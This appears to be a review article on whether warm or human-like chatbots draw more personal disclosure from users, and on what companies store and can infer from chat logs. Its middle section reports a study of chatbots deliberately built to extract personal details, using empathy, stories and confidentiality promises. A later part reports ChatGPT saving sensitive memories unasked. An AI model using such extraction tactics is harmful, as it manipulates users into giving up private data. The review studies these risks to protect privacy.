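Social penetration theory offers one explanation. A companion presents itself as starting a relationship, and people expect relationships to begin with less personal topics. A self-described companion that opens by asking about painful losses skips several stages, and some participants called it intrusive. The same questions seemed more natural after a day of talking about books and recipes. One participant said that the "safe/easy" topics had made them more willing to open up. A stranger on a train isn't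 offering a relationship, so people don't expect the same gradual progression.

This explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. Each combination of chatbot and order had only about 30 people, and a typical conversation lasted three minutes. Besides differing from the companion in memory, the stranger explicitly promised not to judge, and that promise alone could have made people comfortable.

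People's behavior did not clearly match their comfort. They wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers chose not to read the messages, so they did not score the content. Participants were told that the stranger would forget their conversation, but the system logged every message for debugging and counting words. The team had ethics approval and was careful with the text, but a company could make the same promise about a chatbot's memory while keeping a full record on its servers.

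A chatbot's access to past conversations may affect users less than its references to them. In Kirk's trial, people could easily tell whether the model had access to their old chats, but this access had no detectable effect on most outcomes. People found the relationship-seeking versions more personalized even without it. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot that referred directly to past conversations made people more engaged but more worried about privacy, which can be a drawback for a company that wants users to talk freely.

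### Names, faces and longer answers

Several experiments measured how much people typed, but they mostly varied how human the chatbot seemed rather than how warmly it behaved. One of them had only 22 participants, PsyPost reports. Each chatted with "Sam", a chatbot introduced as a human research assistant, and with "Chatbot D12", which followed the same script. People wrote longer answers to Sam about their health, work, social life and goals. They also felt they had disclosed more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting.

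Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the longer answers to Sam can't simply be the result of believing that a person was listening. A human name and job title seem to have been enough to lengthen them. People rated D12 as slightly friendlier but gave it shorter answers, which contained stronger emotion, both positive and negative. Sam therefore drew out more in this small experiment if disclosure is measured by word count, but the opposite might be true if it is measured by emotion.

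Suspicion that the listener is a machine now affects any experiment that labels a listener as human. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, researchers asked people after a medical conversation whether they thought they had chatted with a machine. Agreement averaged 5.92 among people who had used a chatbot, 5.12 among those who had communicated with a human through a computer, and 3.10 among those who had met a human face to face. Many people evidently assume that whoever answers them on a screen is a machine. An experiment that compares "human" and "chatbot" labels may therefore be comparing two groups that both think they are talking to software.

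A face can have an effect similar to a name. Schlögl (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, summarizes an experiment with 178 people, run before today's models were common. A text chatbot appeared as a stylized photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People who saw the photo wrote longer and deeper answers, especially when the chatbot asked about their greatest fear. They also skipped or dodged questions a little less often. Fifteen percent of the robot group avoided at least one question, compared with 10 percent of the photo group, but that was only ten people and six.

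Faces have inconsistent effects on disclosure. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people interact with robots and chatbots, lists a counseling experiment in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality. The effect may depend on the topic and the design.

All three of these designs, and the one with the forgetful stranger, used a chatbot that asked questions. They measured how fully people answer, which may differ from what people volunteer, such as a diagnosis mentioned while asking for help with an email.

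### What people actually typed

Two experiments compared chatbots that differed in manner over several weeks and scored what people wrote. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes the older one, a 2020 study that tested reciprocity with 47 students at a university in Japan. The students talked to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger for about eight minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot was largely scripted and far less capable than a modern language model.

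Every student kept a journal with the chatbot and, on alternate days, answered two sensitive questions, such as whether they had experienced abuse or how they would prefer to die. Sixteen students did only this. The other two groups also had small talk with the chatbot. In one group it made general remarks, and in the other it presented deeper thoughts and feelings as its own, based on a human counselor's background. It disclosed nothing while asking the sensitive questions, so any effect on the answers had to carry over from the small talk.

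On the sensitive questions, students wrote most to the chatbot that had revealed the most and least to the one that had revealed nothing. Two raters scored the answers for depth. Both small-talk groups expressed more feelings than the group without small talk. The groups differed in how much they revealed of their thoughts only from about the ninth day, and they did not differ significantly in how much factual information they gave. On the journal questions, the small-talk groups wrote longer entries, but the entries were no deeper.

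Some students described feeling a need to reciprocate. One said that because the chatbot shared its own experiences in detail, they had a responsibility to answer seriously. Students whose chatbot made no small talk compared it to a stranger or a daily survey, and one found it a little impolite.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that a chatbot's emotional self-disclosure draws out more from users. The group with no disclosure also had no small talk, so its members spent less time with the chatbot and had a duller version of it. The fair comparison is between the two groups that had small talk. There, the chatbot's deeper disclosures produced longer answers but no significant difference in expressed feelings. As Lee describes it, the analysis allowed for differences between questions but not between students. If so, it treated many answers from one talkative student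 as independent evidence, which can make an effect look more certain than it is.

In a second phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional who would receive some of what the students shared. The students continued to disclose as deeply as they had to the chatbot alone, and some of their trust in it appeared to transfer to the professional. This was the project's aim, and it could be useful in a clinic. It also suggests that people who are comfortable with a chatbot may stay open after learning that someone else is involved.

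A formal style can draw out good answers too. *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (2022) reports two studies, which also predate the current generation of chatbots. In the first, people judged a formal style to be more competent and more appropriate when a chatbot asked for sensitive health information. In the second, a chatbot asked people about flossing, and those who didn't floss every day, and so had something to admit, gave better answers to the formal version. Perhaps formality made the chatbot sound like a professional used to such admissions. The study scored the quality of answers, which is not quite the same as how revealing they were, and a formal chatbot can still be kind. But Ibrahim and colleagues counted informal language as part of warmth, so the results are a reason to doubt that informality always helps.

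The strongest test of what people tell a modern chatbot comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text chat, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive tone and wording. They also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. A language model then scored how much information, thought and feeling the user disclosed in each conversation.

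The comparison between the two voices comes closest to testing warmth. People disclosed more information and more thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. They expressed about the same level of feeling to both, and used emotional words at least as often with the neutral voice. They also made more small talk with the engaging voice and went to the neutral one more for advice. The engaging voice may have led people to chat more freely about their lives without bringing them any closer to their deepest feelings, which in the terms of social penetration theory would be more breadth than depth.

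This is roughly the reverse of Lee's result, where the groups differed in feelings but not in information. The experiments differ in so many ways that the conflict may mean little. Lee's chatbot asked everyone the same sensitive questions, while Fang's participants had much more freedom in what they talked about. Fang and colleagues also call their disclosure analysis exploratory, and they used a language model for the scoring. Their finding about information is the more worrying of the two for privacy.

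Users disclosed the most in text chat. Text also had the largest share of empathetic replies, at 47 percent of messages, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral voice. The empathy may have been a result of the disclosure rather than its cause, since a chatbot has more occasion to be sympathetic when users type about their problems. Fang and colleagues suggest that people disclosed more in text because typing is more private than speaking aloud in a shared room. A few of the people Cao interviewed avoided voice chat because they feared getting carried away and saying too much, but given the higher disclosure in text, switching to it might not have protected them.

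A chatbot's manner could also increase disclosure by keeping people talking or bringing them back. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.56 with the neutral one, a difference of about 17 minutes over the four weeks. In Kirk's trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's interest in seeking AI companionship in the future by about 6 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Both teams were studying relationships and well-being rather than data collection. A separate trial with 502 people used chatbots designed to collect data.

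## A trial of chatbots built to collect personal details

A chatbot can get personal information by asking for it or by making users comfortable enough to volunteer it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of chatbots built to keep asking, some of which also had a sympathetic manner. The researchers wanted to know how much someone with bad intentions could extract from users this way.

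### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with four strategies. The ordinary chatbots just held a conversation. The direct chatbots openly asked for personal details. The useful-answers chatbots dealt with the user's request before asking for them. The reciprocal chatbots also helped and asked, but they responded with empathy, validated people's feelings, told short stories about others in similar situations and assured users of confidentiality.

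Six hundred people completed the study through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They earned $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers excluded 60 people who failed attention checks, 30 who hardly used the chatbot and 8 who gave uniform answers on the survey. That left 502 people, 40 to 45 for each chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot, and people could talk about whatever they liked. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterward and let them withdraw their data.

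The team counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model specialized in extracting facts from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and the score was the number of items it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with NuExtract's, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect).

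This score measures only quantity, so a hobby counts as much as a diagnosis, and an invented name as much as a real one. Most of what people shared was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title, while health conditions and income were less common.

### Fewer items, but truer ones

All three data-seeking chatbots collected significantly more personal details than the ordinary chatbot, whose scores clustered near zero. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly fewer than either the direct or the useful-answers chatbot. Those two collected about the same number, perhaps because they behaved alike. In 54 percent of cases, the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for personal details, although nobody had told it to.

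Zhan and colleagues call social strategies "the most effective" in their abstract, even though they say in their discussion of limitations that the reciprocal chatbots got "less but more truthful data". This is because they judge effectiveness by how truthful participants were and how little participants suspected, as well as by the number of items collected.

People felt that the direct and useful-answers chatbots asked for too much, and rated them as riskier for privacy than the reciprocal one. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, found its questions similarly relevant and justified, and were no more likely to say they had given it false information.

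To check these admissions, the team sampled 70 people who said they had given false data and compared their chats with Prolific's records of age, gender, country and a few other details. They could check 41 of the 70, and 40 of those had given false data. Of these 40, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the useful-answers chatbot, 4 to the reciprocal chatbot and 3 to the ordinary one.

These percentages are shares of a small group of confirmed fakers, so they don't mean that 40 percent of people lied to the direct chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's low share is unsurprising, because it seldom asked for anything that people might want to lie about. The other three asked for such details about equally often, so comparing them is fairer, but their shares represent only 16, 17 and 4 people. The sample also leaves out anyone who faked details without admitting it. Among people who claimed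 to have been truthful, the details didn't match for 3 of the 20 the team could verify.

Even so, the pattern fits what people reported in the survey. Many participants lied to hide details that they had already given to Prolific and that the researchers could look up. They seem to have been protecting themselves from the chatbot itself.

Zhan and colleagues didn't report how many true items each chatbot collected, so it is unknown whether the reciprocal one collected more. Suppose a direct chatbot collects ten items, four of them false, and a reciprocal chatbot collects seven, one of them false. Both have collected six true items. The reciprocal chatbot's list is more useful to a data collector because it has fewer false items to weed out, but its users haven't revealed more about themselves.

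Participants' comments suggest why they were more honest with the reciprocal chatbot. Nobody reported discomfort with it, though a few people found its stories inauthentic. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the useful-answers chatbot. One felt "like I was being interrogated".

The chatbots differed in the relevance of their questions as well as in kindness. Users who asked the useful-answers chatbot about changing jobs expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. The reciprocal chatbot's questions tended to follow from what the user had just said. People may have answered them honestly because they made sense, and asking sensible questions doesn't require warmth.

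### The comparison with a web form

The team also showed 50 new people a web form that offered a more personalized chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. Every field was optional. Only 12 people (24 percent) disclosed anything, compared with more than 90 percent of those who talked to data-seeking chatbots. The three people who completed every field all gave false information.

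Zhan and colleagues looked more closely at the two chatbots they considered most successful, both running on the larger Llama model. With the useful-answers version, 39 of 40 people disclosed something, and with the reciprocal version 40 of 43 did. What people told the chatbots was also more personal than their answers to the form's one open question, where they wrote things like "I like country music". One person who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to explain that their mother opposed the marriage.

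The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the comparison favors the chatbots. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas chatbot users had to type something to do the task, and the researchers had already excluded people who barely chatted. The form group also joined separately, so people were not randomly assigned to a form or a chatbot. The chatbots were persistent as well as conversational, so the comparison doesn't measure how much people would tell a chatbot that asked only once.

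### Separating warmth from asking

In the trial, people disclosed more to the empathic chatbot than to the ordinary one, but the whole difference could be due to the empathic chatbot's questions rather than its empathy. It asked for personal details, which the ordinary chatbot rarely did in 85 percent of its conversations.

Differences between the models also suggest that asking for personal details led users to disclose more. Mistral collected the least information, and it tended to ask for details in the first few rounds and then gradually shift to just answering. The larger Llama model collected the most. It often asked several questions at once, and one user told it that most people ask one at a time.

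Comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the two blunter ones is the better test of warmth, since all three asked about equally often. The warmer, reciprocal chatbot got fewer items. This is some evidence against warmth increasing how much people disclose, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers judged how often each chatbot asked, which may miss differences in how many details it requested at a time. The reciprocal chatbot's sympathy and stories also took up room in a short conversation. Its promise to keep the data confidential isn't specific to warmth, since a cold chatbot could promise the same thing.

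The trial's setup also limits its results. The models were small and are now well behind the best ones, though the team found that their replies resembled GPT-4's on a set of test prompts. A more capable model might ask for personal details less clumsily. Each person had one short session, so the trial couldn't detect trust that builds over weeks, which is where the social explanation predicts the largest effect. Paid participants may also answer questions because answering feels like part of the job, or make up a problem because they need something to talk about.

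A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four chatbots that differ only in tone and in whether they ask. The numbers below are invented, and stand for the average count of true personal details per person:

| | Never asks | Asks a fixed set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain tone** | 1 | 6 |
| **Warm tone** | 2 | 7 |

With these results, asking would add five details in either tone, and warmth would add one whether or not the chatbot asked. If the warm chatbot that asks collected 10 details instead of 7, warmth would also be helping the questions draw out more details. Zhan and colleagues had no warm chatbot that didn't ask, so they couldn't fill in the whole table.

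For the experiment to work, the two chatbots that ask for personal details would need to ask the same questions at the same points. All four chatbots would need to give equally useful answers and say the same thing about confidentiality. The researchers should score how sensitive each detail is and check as many details as they can against records. Testing more than one kind of warmth would also help. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed linked their openness to being understood rather than cared for, so a chatbot that accurately understands a user's problem might draw out more than one that is only affectionate.

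*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) came close to testing the right-hand column. A talking robot asked 60 people the same nine questions, starting with whether they would like to be famous and moving on to their most terrible memory. For 20 people, it only asked the questions. For another 20, it also made small responses such as "oh no" while they spoke. For the last 20, it made these responses and then reflected their answers back with empathy, and the researchers set it up not to add questions of its own.

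People talked much more to the empathic listener than to the robot that only asked questions, with a median of about 626 utterances against 249. The evidence that they revealed more is weaker. A language model scored each answer for information, thoughts and feelings, and the groups did not differ significantly overall on any of the three. A second test, for a steady rise in scores from the least to the most attentive robot, was barely significant for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046).

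The groups also didn't differ significantly in how empathetic they found the robot, though they did notice that it listened better, so the study may be better described as varying attentiveness. It may not have fully separated tone from asking either, because the paper's conclusion partly credits the robot's "follow-up questions". Even without a question mark, a reflection like "That sounds like a hard year" can invite someone to continue, which makes tone and asking difficult to separate completely.

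*Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) draws on an experiment that varied how much empathy a health chatbot showed in its words and visuals. The 48 participants played characters from written scenarios, so the medical histories they revealed were invented. This makes the experiment unsuitable for studying privacy, because the participants had none of their own at stake.

### Whether commercial apps ask

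In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) later found a broadly similar effect in a test of 84 people. Chatbots built to collect data drew out more personal details, and users rated them as more empathetic and trustworthy. Both teams designed their own chatbots, so neither result shows what companies' products do.

Audits of companion apps have found plenty of encouragement to share personal information. *Playing Games with My Heart* reports that Replika gave new users a long survey about their desires and mental health. Replika's character also keeps a "diary", and some entries seemed designed to prompt users to discuss particular topics. In all five apps studied, characters expressed openness and vulnerability from the start, which invites users to do the same. But the researchers sent each character only a few messages and didn't count how often it asked for personal information.

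*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a test of Character AI by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, comes closest to counting how many characters ask about the user. Adults posing as children talked to 50 popular characters for 15 minutes each, and continued with a character only if it offered original ideas, could discuss and suggest topics, and "asked questions and expressed curiosity about the user". Twenty-six passed, so at least half of the characters asked about the user, and others may have asked but failed on another criterion. The figure doesn't distinguish questions like "Where do you live?" from ordinary politeness like "How was school?"

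Some apps have asked for personal details more openly. Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *EVA AI Chat Bot & Soulmate* quotes the companion as saying "I'm your best partner and wanna know everything" and asking whether the user is ready to share "all your secrets and desires". Mozilla's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* describes romantic chatbots as "built to ask you endless questions". These reviews date from early 2024, and a few striking lines don't show how often an app asks for such details.

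Even large studies of harm can miss chatbots' questions about personal matters. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classified 10,314 harmful instances in conversations that Replika users had posted online and found 424 privacy violations. That category covers things like a chatbot implying that it spies on people or misuses their data. It would not include a friendly question about the user's marriage, so the low share doesn't show that Replika rarely asks such questions.

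Apps can also learn a lot about users without asking anything in the chat. Natalie Grace Brigham, in *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, lists choices that can expose users, such as the gender they prefer for a companion, which may reveal their sexual orientation. In a test described in KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 10 of 11 apps accepted a simulated child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child.

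An audit of how often apps ask for personal information would not be hard to run. Testers could open new accounts, volunteer nothing, and count the personal questions in every hundred messages, sorted by sensitivity. They could run the same script on a general assistant for comparison. They could also decline to answer and see whether the app drops the subject or asks again the next day.

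## What people reveal in everyday use, and what can be inferred

Records of ordinary use show what people tell chatbots when no researcher has chosen the topic or the chatbot's manner. They contain a lot of personal information, much of which users mention while asking for help with something else. Companies hold most of these records, so several research teams have asked users to download and donate their chat histories.

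### Health details in donated conversations

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analyzed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They signed up through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and shared their full histories in February 2026. The researchers excluded anyone who had sent ten messages or fewer. They then used Llama 3.3, an open language model, to label the riskiest kind of health information in the user's messages in each conversation and assign a risk score from 1 to 5.

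The model found personal health data in 21.31% of conversations and rated 6,532 conversations (3.62%) as high or extreme risk. A score of 4 meant the user had named a hospital, clinic or doctor. A score of 5 meant the conversation included a stigmatized condition, such as HIV or addiction, or a direct identifier, such as a medical record number.

"Health data" is a broad label here. In about two-thirds of the conversations that contained health data, the main disclosure was background, such as the user's age or job, or habits, such as diet and exercise. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of conversations with health data (about 3.4% of all conversations) and stigmatized conditions in 8% (about 1.7%).

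The labeling rules probably inflated the count. They required the model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. A nursing student who asked about insulin doses could have been counted as having diabetes. Two of the researchers checked 200 cases and agreed with the model's labels in 94%, but they were checking whether the labels followed the rules, so the agreement doesn't show that the health details were the users' own.

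The figures could instead be too low, since people with the most to hide may be the least willing to donate their chats. Two-thirds of the donors were men and about three-quarters were under 35. High-risk conversations were more common in Brazil (5.5%) than in the other three countries (3.2% to 3.4%). Zaman and Hoque suggest that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because of long waits for public health care, but they didn't test this.

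### What ChatGPT saved about the donors

ChatGPT's memory feature had saved 7,051 entries about 766 of the donors. To find out whether people had asked it to save them, Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each entry for phrases like "remember this" and their equivalents in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found a request before 4.64% of the entries.

Keyword matching misses requests that people phrase unusually or make a few messages earlier. But even if it had missed 1,000 requests, ChatGPT would still have saved about 81% of the entries unasked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same result, with 96% of 2,050 entries saved unasked, among 80 users who mostly lived in Europe and the United States. It also relied on trigger words, so both audits can miss the same kinds of requests.

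OpenAI said in its help pages that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so an unrequested entry doesn't necessarily break a promise. But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to do this with sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found special category data in 7% of entries, and 54% of their participants had at least one such entry. These entries outnumbered the detected requests to save anything, so on this measure ChatGPT must have saved some of them unprompted.

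Zaman and Hoque also argue that the memory feature turns passing symptoms into lasting labels. In one example, disguised to protect the donor, ChatGPT had recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Someone who asked about a cough in March might still have that entry in November, long after recovering. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the researchers didn't count how often this happened.

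Their counts don't support the related claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share for stigmatized conditions was 8% in conversations and under 5% in memory. High-risk material was equally common in both, at about 3.6%. The labels for memory are inconsistent. The model labeled 41% of entries as health information but scored only 18% above 1 for risk, the score for text with no personal health data. It probably counted plain facts like age and occupation as health information, since these made up 62% of the supposed health entries.

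The audit covers an older version of OpenAI's memory feature. By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced that version, by default, with a summary that doesn't show individual entries, and the researchers could no longer find the entries in the files that users download. The study would now be hard for outsiders to repeat.

### Percentages of what?

*Trust No Bot* (2024) was an early attempt to find personal disclosures in real conversations. It used WildChat, a public collection of chats from a service whose users knew their conversations would be shared. According to Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), the study found widespread disclosure, and standard tools for spotting names and other identifiers missed much of it. But nearly 95% of the people in a later version of WildChat had only one conversation, so the collection provides little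 evidence of how a user's personal history builds up across conversations.

Newer studies cover longer histories or far more users, but their percentages are easy to misread because they depend on whether researchers count messages, conversations or people. If someone mentions migraines once in a ten-message conversation about travel, only one message in ten contains health information, but the whole conversation counts as containing it, and the person counts as a user who talks about health.

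Zaman and Garimella studied messages from the same pool of donors as Zaman and Hoque and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about jobs, education and daily habits. Only about 5% of those messages, or less than 2% of all messages, had a physical or mental health label. That share is lower than 21.31% partly because they counted messages instead of conversations and partly because they defined health information more narrowly.

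*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected conversation histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Each person had at least 100 conversations, so the sample excludes light users. The study sorted conversations by topic, which doesn't establish what users revealed about themselves, because someone can ask about a disease without having it.

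The companies have much larger samples but publish less detail. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Anthropic counted only people asking what they should do in their own lives, so it left out factual questions, including ones that might reveal an illness. According to Medical Economics (2026), OpenAI estimates that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care and that about one in four regular users sends such a message every week.

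| Source | Counted out of | Health | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Hoque | All conversations | 21.3% contain personal health data | Not counted |
| Zaman and Garimella | All messages | About 1.8% mainly reveal health | About 2% mainly reveal wealth or pay |
| Karnam and colleagues | All conversations | 10.1% on health, 5.7% on mental health | 9.4% on finance |
| Anthropic | All conversations | About 1.6% seek health guidance | About 0.6% seek financial guidance |
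| OpenAI, in Medical Economics | All messages | Over 5% on health care | Not given |

These figures don't contradict one another, but they can't be averaged. Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, found that nearly one in five of 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft's Copilot involved personal symptoms or conditions. That share is close to Zaman and Hoque's 21.31%, but the two aren't comparable because Microsoft's sample included only conversations already about health.

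Emotional conversations are even harder to count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has a category called "expressing", for messages that share views or feelings without asking for anything. If the invented user with panic attacks and unpaid rent asked for help writing to the landlord, that message would not count as "expressing". A small share of "expressing" messages would therefore not mean that people reveal few feelings.

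One message can also cover several sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, and someone disputing a medical bill could easily mention both an illness and a shortage of money. People reveal personal details during ordinary tasks too. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, more than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, much like the conversations about health.

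### Working out what users didn't say

Anyone who obtains a chat history can learn more from it than the user meant to reveal. Zaman and Garimella tested this on donated chat histories. They removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

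Some inferences were easy, since a person who writes in Portuguese may well be from Brazil. But the model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as American. It mistook nearly half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify anyone over 45. A wrong inference can still do harm if a company acts on it, and the user may not know that anyone has made it.

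In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) asked how much a single conversation reveals. They made up the conversations because they needed to know the right answers to check guesses, and collecting real people's diagnoses alongside their private chats would have created the risk they were studying.

The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey, each covering 21 attributes such as age, occupation, marital status and history of counseling. A third of the profiles showed low psychological distress, a third moderate and a third serious. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the person in each profile. They told it to write casually, treat personal information as private and avoid volunteering it. Another model, GPT-5.4, played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. GPT-5.4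 then read each finished conversation and offered up to three ranked guesses for any attribute it found evidence about.

It made guesses about 9.03 attributes per conversation on average. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The share of a profile that it recovered follows from these numbers:

9.03 × 0.765 ÷ 21 ≈ 33%

9.03 × 0.943 ÷ 21 ≈ 41%

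In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model recovered at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and in 108 it recovered all six. People with serious distress were no more exposed than the others. Longer conversations revealed slightly more, but length explained only about 4% of the variation. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes within three guesses each, including that the person was a 43-year-old married woman who worked in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

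For the six sensitive attributes, the model is counted as correct if any of its three guesses is right, which is generous. One of the six is a distress score with only three levels, and two others are yes-or-no questions about counseling, so three guesses cover every possible answer. The broader finding doesn't depend on the extra guesses, though, because the model's first guess about mental health conditions was right in 222 of the 240 conversations.

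A more serious problem is that the simulated people talked too much about their symptoms. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real counseling sessions and found almost the same number of attributes per conversation (9.03 against 9.11), but a different mix. Evidence of a mental health condition appeared in 97.5% of the simulated conversations and 57.5% of the real ones, while real clients revealed their age and sex much more often. If such evidence had appeared at the real rate and the model had guessed just as accurately, it would have exposed a condition in about 55% of conversations instead of 92%.

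Simulated users can therefore show that a model can recover facts from a conversation that contains them, but not how often real people give those facts to a chatbot. The counseling transcripts don't show this either, because those clients were talking to a human. The study also counted an attribute as disclosed whenever the model found evidence for it, so it doesn't separate what the simulated people stated from what the model deduced. For example, "I'm 43" and a remark about turning 40 during the pandemic would both count as disclosing age.

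Leaving out your name may protect you less than it seems to. An employer or a relative might still recognize you from a few details, such as that you are a hospital worker of a certain age with depression.

### What users believe about confidentiality

Some people think their chats have the same legal protection as conversations with a clinician. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed that rules such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, covered their chats, which is generally wrong. One woman had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed the terms she had accepted for ChatGPT contained something similar.

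Seventeen of the 21 participants had only vague ideas about how companies store or use what they type, and thirteen said they never read privacy policies. The same number feared that employers, insurers or others might see their chats. But several thought emotional details mattered less than financial ones, a pattern the researchers call "intangible vulnerability". One man had told a chatbot about struggles with his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with, but he worried about hacking mainly if it involved a credit card or his children's school.

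About half of the interviewees tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates. One woman asked ChatGPT to retell her problems as a story about a 65-year-old character in a book. The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and some hoped their data would help others. The interviews, held in 2024, included only people who already confided in chatbots, so they can't show how common these beliefs are.

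People who use companion apps can be guarded about their identity but open about their private lives. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character AI. Several used fake names or withheld photos while discussing their health, family troubles or sex lives. One felt comfortable sharing any text because she thought nobody could trace it back to her, whereas someone could recognize her face. Her reasoning makes sense for a single message, but less so for months of messages.

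Many of the 15 users trusted the companion more than the company behind it. One was happy for the companion to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". In Petronio's theory, that user had accepted the companion as a co-owner of the private information and let it choose the other co-owners. A few worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it keeping too much. For someone who values the relationship, deleting old chats to protect privacy may feel like damaging a friendship.

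### Why these records can't isolate warmth

Zaman and Hoque suggest that ChatGPT's sympathetic tone encourages people to share health details. They couldn't test this because they removed the chatbot's replies before analyzing the data. People who couldn't easily see a doctor might have asked a blunt chatbot the same questions about rashes and blood pressure.

Karnam and colleagues did keep ChatGPT's replies, and their results look more like evidence that warmth encourages disclosure. Users revealed personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way and 20% of those where it didn't. They did so in more than 35% of exchanges where they treated it as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% where they treated it as an adviser or assistant.

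As in Fang's text chats, though, the disclosure may have prompted the sympathy. The researchers' measure of human-like behavior was also much broader than warmth, and most of the instances involved little more than ChatGPT calling itself "I". About a quarter of the companion exchanges were about mental health, which is hard to discuss without revealing something personal. The model that labeled the exchanges may also have classified them as companionship partly because the user was talking openly.

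Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The share of Karnam's participants who revealed something personal in a given month rose from 60–70% to over 90% as ChatGPT's replies became more human-like. But people were also using it for more purposes, and anyone who sends more messages has more chances to reveal something at least once. In the histories Zaman and Garimella studied, disclosures were spread fairly evenly, with 52% in the first half. If people mainly opened up as a relationship grew, we would expect more disclosures in the second half, although a count of messages can't show whether the later ones were more personal.

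In some of the most revealing conversations, users share personal information because the task requires it, however friendly or cold the chatbot is. A cover letter has to include the applicant's work history, and a letter to a landlord about late rent has to mention that the rent is late.

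## What companies keep, review and train on

After a user finishes a letter about late rent and closes the chat, the company still has the text. Storage, memory, human review and training each start under different conditions and often have separate settings, so a user who opts out of one may still be subject to the others.

### The stored log and the safety copy

A chatbot has to process a message in readable form to answer it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company encrypts chats in transit and in storage. This protects them from someone who taps the connection or steals a disk, but it doesn't hide them from OpenAI. Users who don't want a company to process a personal detail in readable form have to leave it out of the chat or run a model on their own computer.

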